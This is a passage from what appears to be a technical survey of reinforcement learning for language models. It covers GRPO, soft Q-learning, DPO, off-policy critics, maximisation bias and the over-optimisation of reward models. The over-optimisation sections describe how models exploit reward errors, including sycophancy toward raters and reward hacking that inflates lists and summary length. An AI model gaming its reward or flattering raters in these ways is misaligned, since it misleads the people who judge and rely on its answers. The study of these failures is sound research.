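Published accounts of recent models fit this pattern. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (Ritter, Oertell et al., 2026) reports that DeepSeek trained R1 with GRPO, and that training for DeepSeek-V3.2 discards answers that have become improbable under the current policy. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 with a squared regression loss and a group baseline, which is closer to value learning. *Prompt replay* (2026) takes its version of GRPO from the 2025 training of OLMo. All of these models have public weights, so they are weak evidence of what companies with closed models do. In November 2026, *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (Manvi,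 Hong et al.) still described GRPO as the standard for training models to reason.

### The best policy contains Q-values

The KL penalty creates an exact link between the two families. For a single prompt, define

V\*(x) = β log Σ π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β)

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp([r(x,y) − V\*(x)]/β)

where the sum runs over all possible answers. The definition of V\* makes the probabilities in π\* add up to 1. Solving the second line for r and putting the result into the objective gives

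J(π) = V\*(x) − β KL(π‖π\*)

A KL divergence is never negative and is 0 only if the two policies are the same, so π\* is the best policy. Rearranging its definition gives

β log (π\*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) = r(x,y) − V\*(x)

The right-hand side is the soft advantage, which is the answer's reward minus the best value the model can achieve with the penalty included. As in contrastive preference learning, the best policy therefore determines the advantage of every answer.

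Suppose the reference is equally likely to give either of two answers, with rewards of 1 and 0, and β = 0.5. The better answer's weight is 0.5 × e², or 3.69, and the other's is 0.5, so the best policy gives the better answer 88% of the time. V\* is 0.72, and the soft advantages are +0.28 and −0.72. With β = 2, the best policy would give the better answer only 62% of the time. If the reference gave the better answer just 1% of the time, the best policy with β = 0.5 would give it only 7% of the time.

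The same relations hold for each token:

Q\*(s,a) = r(s,a) + V\*(s′)

V\*(s) = β log Σₐ π_ref(a|s) exp(Q\*(s,a)/β)

π\*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp([Q\*(s,a) − V\*(s)]/β)

Soft Q-learning replaces the maximum in the Q-learning target with this V\*. In the example, V\* approaches the maximum of 1 as β approaches 0, and approaches the reference's average reward of 0.5 as β grows.

The updates match too. For whole answers, let Q = V + β log(π/π_ref), where V and π share the parameters θ. Soft Q-learning reduces ½(r − Q)², so one step moves θ in the direction

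(r − V − β log(π/π_ref)) × (β∇log π + ∇V)

The part with ∇log π is β times a policy gradient on the reward minus the KL penalty, with V as the baseline. The part with ∇V trains V as a critic. On average, a step of soft Q-learning on fresh answers is therefore an actor-critic step. *Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) cites Schulman, Chen and Abbeel's 2017 paper on the subject, *Equivalence between policy gradients and soft Q-learning*.

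The equivalence holds only for answers sampled from the current policy. With older answers, a policy gradient averages over the wrong distribution, but the squared error is still 0 for every answer when the policy is optimal. Minimising the squared error can therefore find the optimal policy from old data if the data cover enough different answers.

### DPO as learning a Q-function

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the special case of contrastive preference learning mentioned earlier, applies this relation to whole answers. Replacing each reward in the Bradley–Terry model with V\*(x) + β log(π/π_ref) gives

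P(y₁ ≻ y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(β log (π(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)) − β log (π(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x))))

V\* cancels because both answers have the same prompt. DPO then adjusts the policy until these probabilities match the raters' choices. A policy with the 88% and 12% from the example predicts that raters will prefer the better answer 73% of the time, as a reward model would for a reward difference of 1. DPO samples no new answers and needs no critic.

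It can also be read as learning a Q-function. Before the last token the reward is 0, so Q\*(s,a) = V\*(s′), and for each token

β log (π\*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)) = V\*(s′) − V\*(s)

If the best achievable value starts at 0.5, falls to 0.2 after a mistake, rises to 0.9 after a correction and ends at 1, the tokens' log ratios, multiplied by β, are −0.3, +0.7 and +0.1, the same credit that a perfect critic of this kind would give with λ = 0. In principle, a model can therefore learn which tokens mattered from comparisons of whole answers, but how well this works depends on how well the model generalises, because the data contain only a tiny fraction of possible answers.

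DPO's loss also depends only on how likely the two answers are relative to each other. If the chosen answer's probability falls from 10% to 5% and the rejected one's from 10% to 1%, the loss improves although both answers have become less likely. *Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which both probabilities fell so far that the model's accuracy dropped to 0.

### Learning from old answers

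Policy gradient training of large models is rarely fully on-policy. Ritter and colleagues explain that developers often use one piece of software to generate answers and another to train the model, and the two can assign different probabilities to the same text even with the same weights. The generating software may also be running an older version of the model.

PPO and GRPO use probability ratios to correct for small differences between the current policy and the one that generated the data. But *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) found that when the data are very old, plain REINFORCE became much worse and PPO stopped improving, while DPO did somewhat better. Clipping also has no effect on the first step from π_old. Ritter and colleagues point out that a large first step can move the policy far from π_old, and clipping can't bring it back.

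Their own method, OAPL, uses the soft advantage instead. For each group of answers, it estimates V\* as β times the logarithm of the average of exp(r/β), and trains the policy so that β log(π/π_old) equals r − V\*. Suppose one of four answers is correct and earns a reward of 1, the others earn 0, and β = 0.5. Then V\* is 0.48, and training aims to make the correct answer about 2.8 times as probable as before and each wrong answer about 0.39 times as probable. Once an answer's probability reaches its target, training stops changing it, however often the algorithm reuses that answer.

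OAPL outperformed a version of GRPO with importance weights on three maths competitions. In programming, a model trained with OAPL matched one trained with GRPO from about a third as many answers, even though the policy that generated them was up to 400 updates old.

Policy gradient methods are also becoming more efficient by reusing older data. In *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*, Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026) stored answers with large advantages and mixed them with fresh ones. This method beat ordinary GRPO at three model sizes. In *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026), a version of GRPO adapted to much older data scored 38.6% on a coding task, compared with 39.3% for the standard version.

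### Early Q-learning for language models

Researchers first turned to Q-learning because so much recorded conversation already exists. For this reason, *LMRL Gym* (2023), a benchmark for multi-turn tasks, calls learning from a fixed dataset an ideal setting for language models.

Implicit Language Q-Learning (ILQL) was an influential method from 2022. Ordinary Q-learning takes a maximum over possible replies, which is risky with a fixed dataset because the maximum may come from a reply that was never tried and whose value the network overestimates. *Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) explains how ILQL learns both Q and V, using an asymmetric loss for V. If the loss weights underestimates nine times as heavily as overestimates, and the recorded actions in a state have Q-values of 1 and 0 equally often, V settles at 0.9. This is close to the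 maximum but is computed only from recorded actions. When the model generates text, ILQL raises the probability of tokens with a high advantage.

ArCHer (2024) combines the two descriptions of text generation. It learns values for whole messages from stored conversations and uses them as the critic for a policy gradient over tokens. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents* (2026) also assigns values to whole messages, but learns them from a fixed dataset, as ILQL does.

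Hong, Dragan and Levine (2024), in *Q-SFT*, cite evaluations in which supervised fine-tuning outperformed Q-learning on many language tasks. They suggest two causes. The targets in Q-learning keep changing, which makes training large networks unstable. The values also come from a new output layer trained from scratch, which wastes some of what the model already knows.

Hong and colleagues' method, Q-SFT, stores Q-values in the model's token probabilities. It trains the model to predict recorded tokens, as in supervised fine-tuning, but weights each one by its estimated Q-value, which lies between 0 and 1. Suppose people continued a conversation with one of two tokens, each half the time, and the tokens' Q-values are 0.8 and 0.2. The model learns probabilities of roughly 0.4 and 0.1, and spreads the rest over other tokens. Dividing by the original 0.5 recovers the Q-values. Hong and colleagues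 proved that, except for tokens with very low Q-values, the learned probability lies between the Q-value and the Q-value multiplied by the token's frequency in the data.

### Q♯, ShiQ and TBRM

Zhou and colleagues left the large model unchanged and trained a small one to guide it. Their method, Q♯, relies on the fact that adding a token to a text has only one possible result. The soft Q-value then simplifies to

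Q\*(s,a) = β log E[exp(r/β)]

where the average runs over the ways the reference model might finish the text after token a. The small model learns from finished answers how likely each reward is, so it has a fixed target and needs no bootstrapping. When the large model writes, Q♯ multiplies each token's probability by exp(Q\*/β).

The soft average can rank branches differently from the plain average. In an example from the paper, one branch always earns a reward of 0.1, while another earns 1 in 5% of cases and 0 otherwise. The first has the higher average reward under the reference model, 0.1 to 0.05. But with β = 0.1, the second has a soft Q-value of 0.70, because a guided model will be able to choose the successful continuation when it gets there. Controlled decoding (CD), an earlier method, used the plain average.

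Zhou and colleagues also tested a puzzle in which several paths lead out from a centre and the model must write the one that reaches a given goal. Ordinary training had taught the models to pick a first step at random and then follow that path, which is right one time in five if there are five paths. REINFORCE did no better than this shortcut, while Q♯ and CD were almost perfectly accurate. The researchers think policy-based methods failed because a network has trouble unlearning a shortcut.

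ShiQ, which Clavier and colleagues developed at the company Cohere, changes the language model itself. It deals with three obstacles:

- **Writing with two models.** A direct version of soft Q-learning needs both the reference and the learned Q-values to choose a token. ShiQ rewrites the equation so that the trained model's own logits are enough.
- **Arbitrary logits.** ShiQ measures values relative to those implied by the reference model's logits. This is a form of potential-based shaping, and with a reward of 0 it leaves the reference model unchanged.
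- **Slow credit.** ShiQ compares the value at each token with all the rewards and penalties that follow, so the final reward reaches every token in one update.

The method learns from single scored answers and doesn't need pairs of answers. On data about helpful and harmless answers, it did about as well as CoPG, a policy-based method that can train on old data, while DPO reached a narrower range of rewards. The method had a clearer advantage in multi-turn tasks where a model had to call software functions in the right order, because it could use the separate reward for each turn.

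Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization*, went further in simplifying the loss. Their method, TBRM, also treats the logits as Q-values, but adds up the errors over a whole answer and squares the total once. It needs no critic and only one answer per prompt. The table shows some of the results for Q♯ and TBRM on maths problems, where the reward was 1 for a correct answer:

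| Method and model | Test | Accuracy | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q♯, 1B model guiding Llama 3 8B | School maths (GSM8K) | 78.4% | 69.1% unguided, 77.8% with CD |
| Q♯, 1B model guiding Llama 3.1 70B | Competition maths (MATH) | 63.1% | 60.6% unguided |
| TBRM, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one answer per prompt | MATH | 78.6% | 76.4% with PPO |
| TBRM, same model, four answers per prompt | AIME 2024, a harder competition | 30.5% | 28.9% with GRPO |

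The gains over established methods are small. TBRM beat GRPO by an average of 1.3 percentage points over six tests, and with one answer per prompt it scored below PPO on AIME 2024. It also took 22.5% less time and a third less memory than PPO, which may matter more. Q♯ also gained little over CD, but it changed the reference model's behaviour much less, with a KL divergence of 2.65 compared with 6.39 on the school problems.

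### Better critics for long tasks

A critic has to compare possible actions as well as predict whether a task will succeed. *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) tested whether PPO's critics could do this for agents that work through long tasks. Far from the end of a task, the critics ranked pairs of actions little better than chance, even though they had some ability to predict the final reward. *ProAct* (2026) suggests a reason. Language models act too slowly to collect the millions of steps that small game-playing agents can use to train a critic.

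Manvi and colleagues trained a critic that evaluates a partial answer using other answers to the same problem, each marked correct or incorrect. These show both what earns a reward and how the model tends to continue. The extra information doesn't bias the policy gradient, because the other answers are independent of the one being evaluated. It also isn't needed after training, when the model runs without the critic.

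This cut the critic's error by more than half. The researchers then trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 1,024 new answers per method:

| Training method | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023, an easier competition |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5% | 45.6% |
| DPO | 14.5% | 46.7% |
| GRPO | 19.0% | 58.1% |
| PPO, ordinary critic, λ = 0.99 | 17.3% | 55.1% |
| PPO, ordinary critic, λ = 0 | 11.5% | 47.8% |
| PPO, better-informed critic, λ = 0.99 | 16.6% | 57.4% |
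| PPO, better-informed critic, λ = 0 | 29.3% | 70.3% |

Relying entirely on the critic harmed the model when the critic was ordinary but helped a great deal when it was well informed. This suggests that inaccurate value estimates, rather than value learning itself, had held these methods back. The comparison with GRPO is less even because both critics had also learned from a large set of earlier answers. The study covers only maths and one small model, and the critic stayed fixed while the policy learned.

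Other recent work improves the critic's data or its output. Jiang, Jurayj and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUS*, sample extra continuations from the points where they expect the added data to reduce the critic's error most. This raised the score on one benchmark from 52.4 to 56.5. The critic in *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (2025) describes in words what is likely to happen next, which suits a language model better than predicting a number. A critic can also help after training. The agent in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) can propose several next steps and take the one with the highest Q-value.

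### What changes when the other party is a person

Estimating rewards across turns should help most in conversations. Suppose a chatbot can either guess what a user wants, for a reward of 0.6 now and 0.3 after the next turn, or ask a clarifying question, for 0.2 now and 0.9 after the next turn. Asking earns more in total (1.1 instead of 0.9), but a system that treats each answer as a separate task will guess because the immediate reward is higher. A policy gradient method can also learn to ask if it uses the reward for the whole conversation, but it then has to separate the effect of one question from everything else that was said, which is easier with a good critic.

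Value-based methods can also learn from recorded conversations. The current reward model can rescore these conversations, as in the Atari experiments, but it can't show how users would have replied to a different answer.

Users' replies also break an assumption in the proofs for two newer methods, Q♯ and TBRM, that each action has only one possible result. This is true of adding a token but not of sending a message to a person. *Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) describes the underlying difficulty, the double-sampling problem. If the next state is random, an unbiased gradient of the squared error requires two independent samples of that state.

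If a message leads equally often to a reply worth 1 and a reply worth 0, its Q-value should be 0.5. An algorithm that adjusts all the values together can reduce the squared error by moving the values of the two replies closer together. If it gives equal weight to the errors before and after the reply, it will value the replies at 0.75 and 0.25. Ordinary Q-learning avoids this by treating the next value as fixed during each update, but its targets then change as it learns. Sampling two independent replies to the same message also avoids the problem, which is possible with a simulated user but not with a person who has already replied.

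The results for the newer value-based methods come from maths problems, puzzles, function calls and reward models, not from conversations with people. In the test on helpful and harmless answers, a reward model scored each system's answers to 128 prompts, so the result measures how well ShiQ satisfies predicted human preferences. Clavier and colleagues warn that their method assumes a reliable reward model, which is rarely available in practice.

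## How each method magnifies errors in the reward

People's judgements contain both random and systematic errors. Random errors, such as pressing the wrong button, are equally likely to go either way. Systematic errors always point in the same direction, as when raters prefer the longer of two answers whether or not the extra text helps. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reports that human annotators typically agree on only 60 to 75% of comparisons. Collecting more feedback averages out the random errors, but it only makes a learner more confident in a bias that all raters share.

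### Random errors in a policy gradient

Suppose a person scores every action, and each score is the true reward r plus an error ε that averages 0 for each action. The average REINFORCE update is then the same as without errors:

E[(r + ε) ∇ log π(a|s)] = E[r ∇ log π(a|s)]

Individual updates become much noisier, though. In the corridor example with a baseline, a move right from square 3 changed the preference for "right" by 0.165 before multiplication by the learning rate. Normally distributed reward errors with a variance of 1 add noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to this change, so more than a third of these updates go in the wrong direction. Averaging 100 such updates reduces the noise's standard deviation to 0.05.

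Slips on a two-button control bias the average reward toward 0. If a trainer presses the wrong button a fifth of the time, an intended +1 averages 0.6 and an intended −1 averages −0.6. This slows learning, but the better action still has the higher average reward.

GRPO magnifies small errors in the reward when answers are about equally good, because it divides by the standard deviation of their scores. The errors still cancel on average, but they make the policy fluctuate more during training.

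### Random errors in a maximum

Q-learning also averages out the errors in the estimate for a single action. But the maximum in its target magnifies errors, because it tends to pick the action whose value is most overestimated.

Suppose ten actions are equally good, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a variance of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the ten is too high by an average of 1.54, which is called maximisation bias. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) shows that the errors don't have to be independent. If the ten errors add up to 0 and have a mean square of 1, the highest estimate is at least 0.33 too high.

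Bootstrapping then passes the bias from state to state. If the same kind of error recurs in every state, and b is the bias already in the next state's estimates, an update produces a bias of

γ(b + 1.54)

With γ = 0.9 and b starting at 0, the bias is 1.4 after one round of updates, 2.6 after two and 3.8 after three. It settles where b = 0.9(b + 1.54), which gives b = 9 × 1.54, or about 13.9. With γ = 0, errors don't pass between states, so a myopic learner such as TAMER avoids this accumulation, although it may still choose an action whose reward it overestimates.

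The calculation assumes that the errors never shrink. Watkins and Dayan's proof still holds for a table of estimates with suitably falling learning rates, so the bias eventually disappears in that case. With a constant rate of 0.2, the variance of an estimate in a one-step task remains a ninth of the variance of the individual scores, so scores with a standard deviation of 3 would be enough to produce the errors in the example.

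A bias that is equal everywhere does not change the ranking of actions, so it does no harm. But suppose the cart can either enter a dock worth 1 or drive to a junction with ten passages, all worth 0. With γ = 0.9, the estimate for driving to the junction averages 0.9 × 1.54 = 1.39, so the cart will often choose the junction.

In six Atari games, van Hasselt and colleagues found that a deep Q-network's value estimates ended up well above the returns the agent earned. In two of the games the gap was extreme, and the agent's score fell when the overestimation began. The games supplied exact rewards, so these errors came from the network's approximations. Mistakes by human trainers would add another source of error.

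Policy gradient updates have no such maximum, but off-policy actor-critic methods such as DDPG can have the same problem because their policies follow a learned Q-function.

### Double Q-learning and pessimistic estimates

Double Q-learning keeps two sets of estimates, A and B, and uses each experience to update only one of them. When it updates A, the target is

r + γ Q_B(s′, a\*), where a\* is the action with the highest Q_A(s′, a)

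A chooses the action and B supplies its value. In the example with ten equal actions, A still picks the action whose value it overestimates most, but B's error for that action is independent and averages 0, so the bias disappears. *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (2021) explains that if the actions differ in value, A sometimes picks a worse one, so the estimate tends to be slightly too low.

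Van Hasselt and colleagues adapted this to deep Q-networks by using an older copy of the network as B. Their version, Double DQN, gave more accurate values and higher scores in several games. But the older copy shares some of the current network's errors, and *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes the remedy as only partial.

Another option is to learn several estimates for each action and use the lowest. TD3, the off-policy method in the driving comparison, takes the lower of two critics. *Maxmin Q-learning* (2020) extends this idea to any number of estimates and points out that averaging them can never fully remove the bias. For ten equal actions with independent errors, the remaining bias in the maximum is:

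| Estimates per action | Using their average | Using the lowest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.54 | 1.54 |
| 2 | 1.09 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 0.00 |

With more than four sets of estimates, using the lowest makes the values too low. The right number of sets depends on the size of the errors and the number of actions, which a designer rarely knows in advance. None of these methods helps with a bias that all raters share, because it causes the same error in every set of estimates.

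### Actions that no person has judged

Errors are hardest to correct for actions that are missing from the data. Suppose a chatbot learns from recorded conversations and can choose among ten equally good replies, but people responded to only two of them. With enough data, the errors for those two replies average out. If the estimates for the other eight keep independent errors with a variance of 1, the highest estimate is too high by about 1.42 on average, and Q-learning's maximum will usually select it.

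An agent that acts for itself will eventually try the overrated reply and find out that it is no better, but an agent that learns only from recorded data never will. *Adapting Double Q-Learning for Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2023) adds that off-policy methods with bootstrapping are especially sensitive to such errors, because the errors pass backwards through an episode and accumulate. A flexible network doesn't solve this. In one of van Hasselt and colleagues' examples, a more flexible function matched all the sampled values but made larger errors between them.

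The usual remedy is to keep the learner close to the behaviour in the data. *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019), which trained chatbots on recorded conversations with people, used a KL penalty to do this. It also describes batch-constrained Q-learning, which generates candidate actions from a model of the recorded behaviour and uses the Q-function to choose only among those.

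A plain policy gradient method updates only on actions that the agent took and that received a reward. When people supply the rewards, they have judged every action used in an update. With a reward model, however, the policy can drift towards actions unlike any that people judged, and its updates then depend on the reward model's extrapolations.

### How a slip becomes a lasting error

Random errors cancel in a policy gradient only if each action gets a fresh judgement. A reward model learns from a limited set of comparisons and then repeats the same errors every time. If raters' mistakes lead it to overrate a certain phrase, the agent gets extra reward whenever it uses that phrase. The reward model has turned random errors into a systematic one, which a policy gradient method exploits too.

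Suppose the true quality of a chatbot's answers has a variance of 1, and the reward model's error is independent of quality and also has a variance of 1. The answer that the reward model scores highest out of ten has an average predicted gain of 1.54 × √2 = 2.18. Only half of that gain is real, and the rest is error. The same effect inflated Q-learning's target, and it occurs whenever a system selects by an imperfect score.

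Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) made the closest comparison of the two families when some labels are wrong. In *B-Pref*, they trained simulated robots with the off-policy method PEBBLE and the PPO version of the 2017 preference method. In one condition, a simulated teacher gave the wrong answer 10% of the time.

Both methods did fairly well with correct labels and often poorly with wrong ones. PEBBLE did better in most environments, so the risk of overestimation didn't outweigh its other advantages. But both methods learned from a reward model, and no real people took part, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of maximisation bias.

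### Over-optimisation

Systematic error affects both families, because both maximise whatever reward they receive. If raters give 0.1 too much for every extra sentence, Q-learning adds the 0.1 to its values and policy gradient methods add it to the return. With γ = 0.9, an error of 0.1 at every step adds up to 1. Sycophancy, which means telling raters what they want to hear, exploits this kind of error.

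*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the founding study of how this develops during training. Human evaluation would have required a huge number of judgements, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They had this "gold" model label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller "proxy" models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of those pairs. Finally, they optimised a language model against each proxy and scored its answers with the gold model.

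They compared PPO with best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n answers and the system returns the one with the highest proxy score. The proxy score kept rising with both, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these curves fitted the gold score:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

PPO: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. Roughly, α sets the initial gain and β sets how quickly further optimisation reduces it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and loses its whole gain at twice that distance. The PPO curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and loses its gain at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

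PPO needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n both to improve and to over-optimise, so the two methods can optimise by different amounts at the same KL divergence. When compared at equal proxy scores, their curves looked more alike, and PPO's reached a higher peak.

Larger reward models were more robust, with a smaller β. More data helped too, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the models were hardly better than chance. Training four times on the same comparisons gave no improvement, while using four times as many comparisons helped substantially. A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and so gained less, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

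Gao and colleagues think two kinds of error explain the curves. Independent errors, like those in the best-of-ten example, make the true gain smaller than the predicted gain but can't by themselves make the true gain fall. The fall probably comes from errors on answers unlike the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the comparisons, a reward model may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps.

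The gold model labelled every pair consistently, so the experiment measures only how badly a reward model can misrepresent the judgements it learned from, not mistakes by raters. If people overrate long answers, a reward model that matches their judgements perfectly will too.

### What later studies confirmed and revised

Methods without a separate reward model can also over-optimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for over-optimisation in PPO also fits DPO and related methods, with GPT-4 as the judge. Correcting for length during training didn't remove the problem and may have made it worse.

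Retraining the reward model on fresh feedback helps, as it did in the Atari experiments. Gao and colleagues' formula predicts that splitting training into k rounds raises the final gold score by βd log k, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from eight to sixteen. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites later work that found, as expected, that retraining slows over-optimisation but brings less benefit with each round.

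The 2022 study found no clean rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one in which the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Beyond a KL divergence of about log M, more optimisation brings no further benefit and risks over-optimisation. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000, the range they tested, raises √log M by only about 40%.

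A 70-billion-parameter gold model supplied the labels, and the predicted curve fitted the results well, even when random noise changed 33.6% of the labels. But for the smallest reward models, a formula with log M in place of √(log M) fitted about equally well. Aouad and colleagues used best-of-n and an idealised form of KL-penalised training, and left human preferences and actual policy training to later work.

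Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, replaced the square-root rule for the KL divergence with an exact formula for the largest possible gain. Best-of-n came close to this limit in tests on safety and summarisation, while PPO, GRPO and DPO fell well short. They also showed that the harm from reward errors can grow exponentially as the KL penalty weakens.

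Suppose a model gives a certain bad answer once in 1,000 tries, and the reward model scores it 1 point higher than every other answer. If the penalty's weight is 0.5, the best policy under this reward gives the bad answer 0.7% of the time. If the weight is 0.1, it does so 96% of the time.

### Why a KL penalty can fail

A KL penalty limits how often the policy can give answers that were rare before training. The penalty works less well if a few of those answers have enormous reward errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that it can fail completely when the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning the probability of a large error falls more slowly than any exponential.

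Suppose the probability of an error above t is 1/t³. A policy could behave almost exactly as before but give answers with errors above t with probability 1/t. This raises the average reward by at least 1, because a reward above t arrives once in t tries. The table compares the KL divergence this requires with the cost for a light-tailed error, whose probability of exceeding t is e⁻ᵗ:

| Threshold t | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
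|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.99 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00003 | 1.00 |

When the reward is heavy-tailed, the KL penalty approaches 0 even though the reward gain doesn't. The policy scores higher, but its answers are on average no more useful than before. This is a flaw in the objective, so it also affects value-based methods. In soft Q-learning, the value V\* contains an average of exp(r/β), which is infinite for a heavy-tailed reward.

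Real reward models seem less extreme. Kwa and colleagues sampled tens of thousands of texts and found mostly light-tailed rewards, though one test was ambiguous. They also searched for texts with unusually high rewards. Using the best one 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of about 13 and raised the average reward by only about 0.02. A more thorough search might find worse cases, but training won't necessarily produce a harmful policy just because one exists.

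Light-tailed errors alone don't guarantee safety either. Kwa and colleagues proved that optimisation keeps improving true quality if the errors are both light-tailed and independent of quality. Gao and colleagues saw quality fall, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors in that study weren't independent, and that answers with large errors tended to be bad in other ways.

Capping the reward prevents the heavy-tailed failure, but it can remove important information. For instance, if a trading agent receives the same penalty for a large loss and a ruinous one, it has no incentive to distinguish them.

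### Ensembles, early stopping and conservative rewards

An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same answer. Coste and colleagues trained five on the same data with different random seeds and compared three ways of combining their scores. Suppose the five models score one answer 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, and all give another 1.5. The mean favours the first answer, 2 to 1.5. The other two methods, taking the lowest score and subtracting half the variance from the mean, favour the second answer, by 1.5 to 1 and 1.5 to 0.

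With best-of-n sampling, ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and by up to about 75% when a quarter of the labels were wrong. The two conservative methods showed no over-optimisation, but averaging the ensemble's scores did when the labels were noisy. With PPO, the conservative methods reduced over-optimisation but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 stopped it without noticeably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which reduced performance substantially.

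These results came from a gold model and random labelling errors. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preference data and were less optimistic. They compared ensembles whose members shared the same initial training on text with ensembles whose members did that training separately. In one summarisation test with best-of-n, a larger reward model rated the selected summary above one from the original model 85.3% of the time when a single reward model made the selection, 87.3% when a shared-training ensemble did and 90% when a separately trained ensemble did.

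But the reward models in the ensemble often made the same mistakes. During PPO training for helpfulness, the share of answers written as lists rose from about 8% in the preference data to roughly 50%. In another task, summaries became twice as long. Training for factual accuracy instead produced shorter summaries that left out numbers. All the reward models favored these changes, so disagreement among them did not reveal the errors.

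Monteiro Paes and colleagues' theory explains both results. Averaging more reward models brings the outcome closer to that of the true reward if their errors are independent and average 0, but shared errors remain. Ensembles also need extra memory and computation, which *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) cites as a reason to look for measures of uncertainty that use less of both.

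Early stopping takes less compute, and in Gao and colleagues' experiments it worked as well as a KL penalty. With or without the penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. It is hard to know when to stop, because the proxy score is still rising when true quality begins to fall.

Developers therefore need a separate judge. Eisenstein and colleagues found that a judge trained on the same preferences as the reward models missed some of the decline that an independent language model detected. A reward model's accuracy on a fixed test isn't a reliable guide to policy quality either. In the same study, the 25 reward models for each task and size had nearly equal accuracy, but two with different initial training chose different best answers from the same 16 more than half the time. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) also distinguishes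 test accuracy from the quality of the policy that a reward model produces.

None of these experiments compared the two families on the same flawed reward from real people. In the table, † marks effects for which the evidence comes from theory or from simulated or programmed rewards.

| Type of error | Effect in Q-learning | Effect in policy gradients | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh random slips | The maximum overestimates values, and bootstrapping spreads the bias † | Noisier updates, but no bias if the errors average 0 † | More feedback; for Q-learning, double or pessimistic estimates |
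| Slips fixed in a reward model | The agent learns them as real value, on top of any maximisation bias † | Part of the predicted gain is false † | More comparisons; ensembles, if errors are independent |
| Errors on actions nobody has judged | Overrated actions stay overrated when the agent learns only from records † | Harmful mainly when a reward model supplies the reward † | Fresh judgements; staying close to judged behaviour |
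| Bias shared by raters or reward models | The agent learns the bias as real value † | Over-optimisation, such as too many lists and overlong summaries | Early stopping or a KL penalty limits it; correcting it takes better judgements |
| Heavy-tailed errors | Rare, extreme rewards dominate soft values † | Rare, extreme answers pay off despite a KL penalty † | Bounded rewards, if large differences don't matter |

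## Learning from people who are using the product

People using a product give feedback as a by-product of doing something else, such as choosing a video or accepting a suggested line of code, whereas raters know they are judging an answer. Ordinary use produces far more feedback than raters could, at almost no extra cost. But a click is not a considered judgement, since someone may click on a video because of its thumbnail and regret it soon afterwards without telling the system.

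To compute a reward from how people use a product, a developer has to decide which events count, how long after an action to count them, and which outcomes earn 0. Suppose 20% of the people shown one video click on it and watch for half a minute on average, while 10% of those shown another click and watch for 12 minutes. The first video earns a higher average reward if each click is worth 1 (0.2 versus 0.1), but the second does if each minute watched is worth 1 (1.2 versus 0.1). Neither reward measures whether people were glad they watched.

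### A REINFORCE recommender

YouTube tested both families of algorithms in the late 2010s. In *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018) trained a model to pick candidates from millions of videos, and a separate model then ranked those candidates. They chose a policy gradient because value-based methods can be unstable with neural networks. The return covered what a user did over the next 4 to 10 hours, and a video that nobody clicked had a return of 0. Since plain REINFORCE learns nothing from a return of 0, the policy learned only from videos that people had clicked.

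The data came from earlier versions of the model and from other recommenders. The researchers illustrate the danger of learning from such data with ten items worth 1 to 10 points, where the old system shows the worst item 18% of the time and the best 2%. Without a correction, the new policy chooses each item in proportion to its reward multiplied by how often the old system showed it, so it picks the best item only 4.5% of the time.

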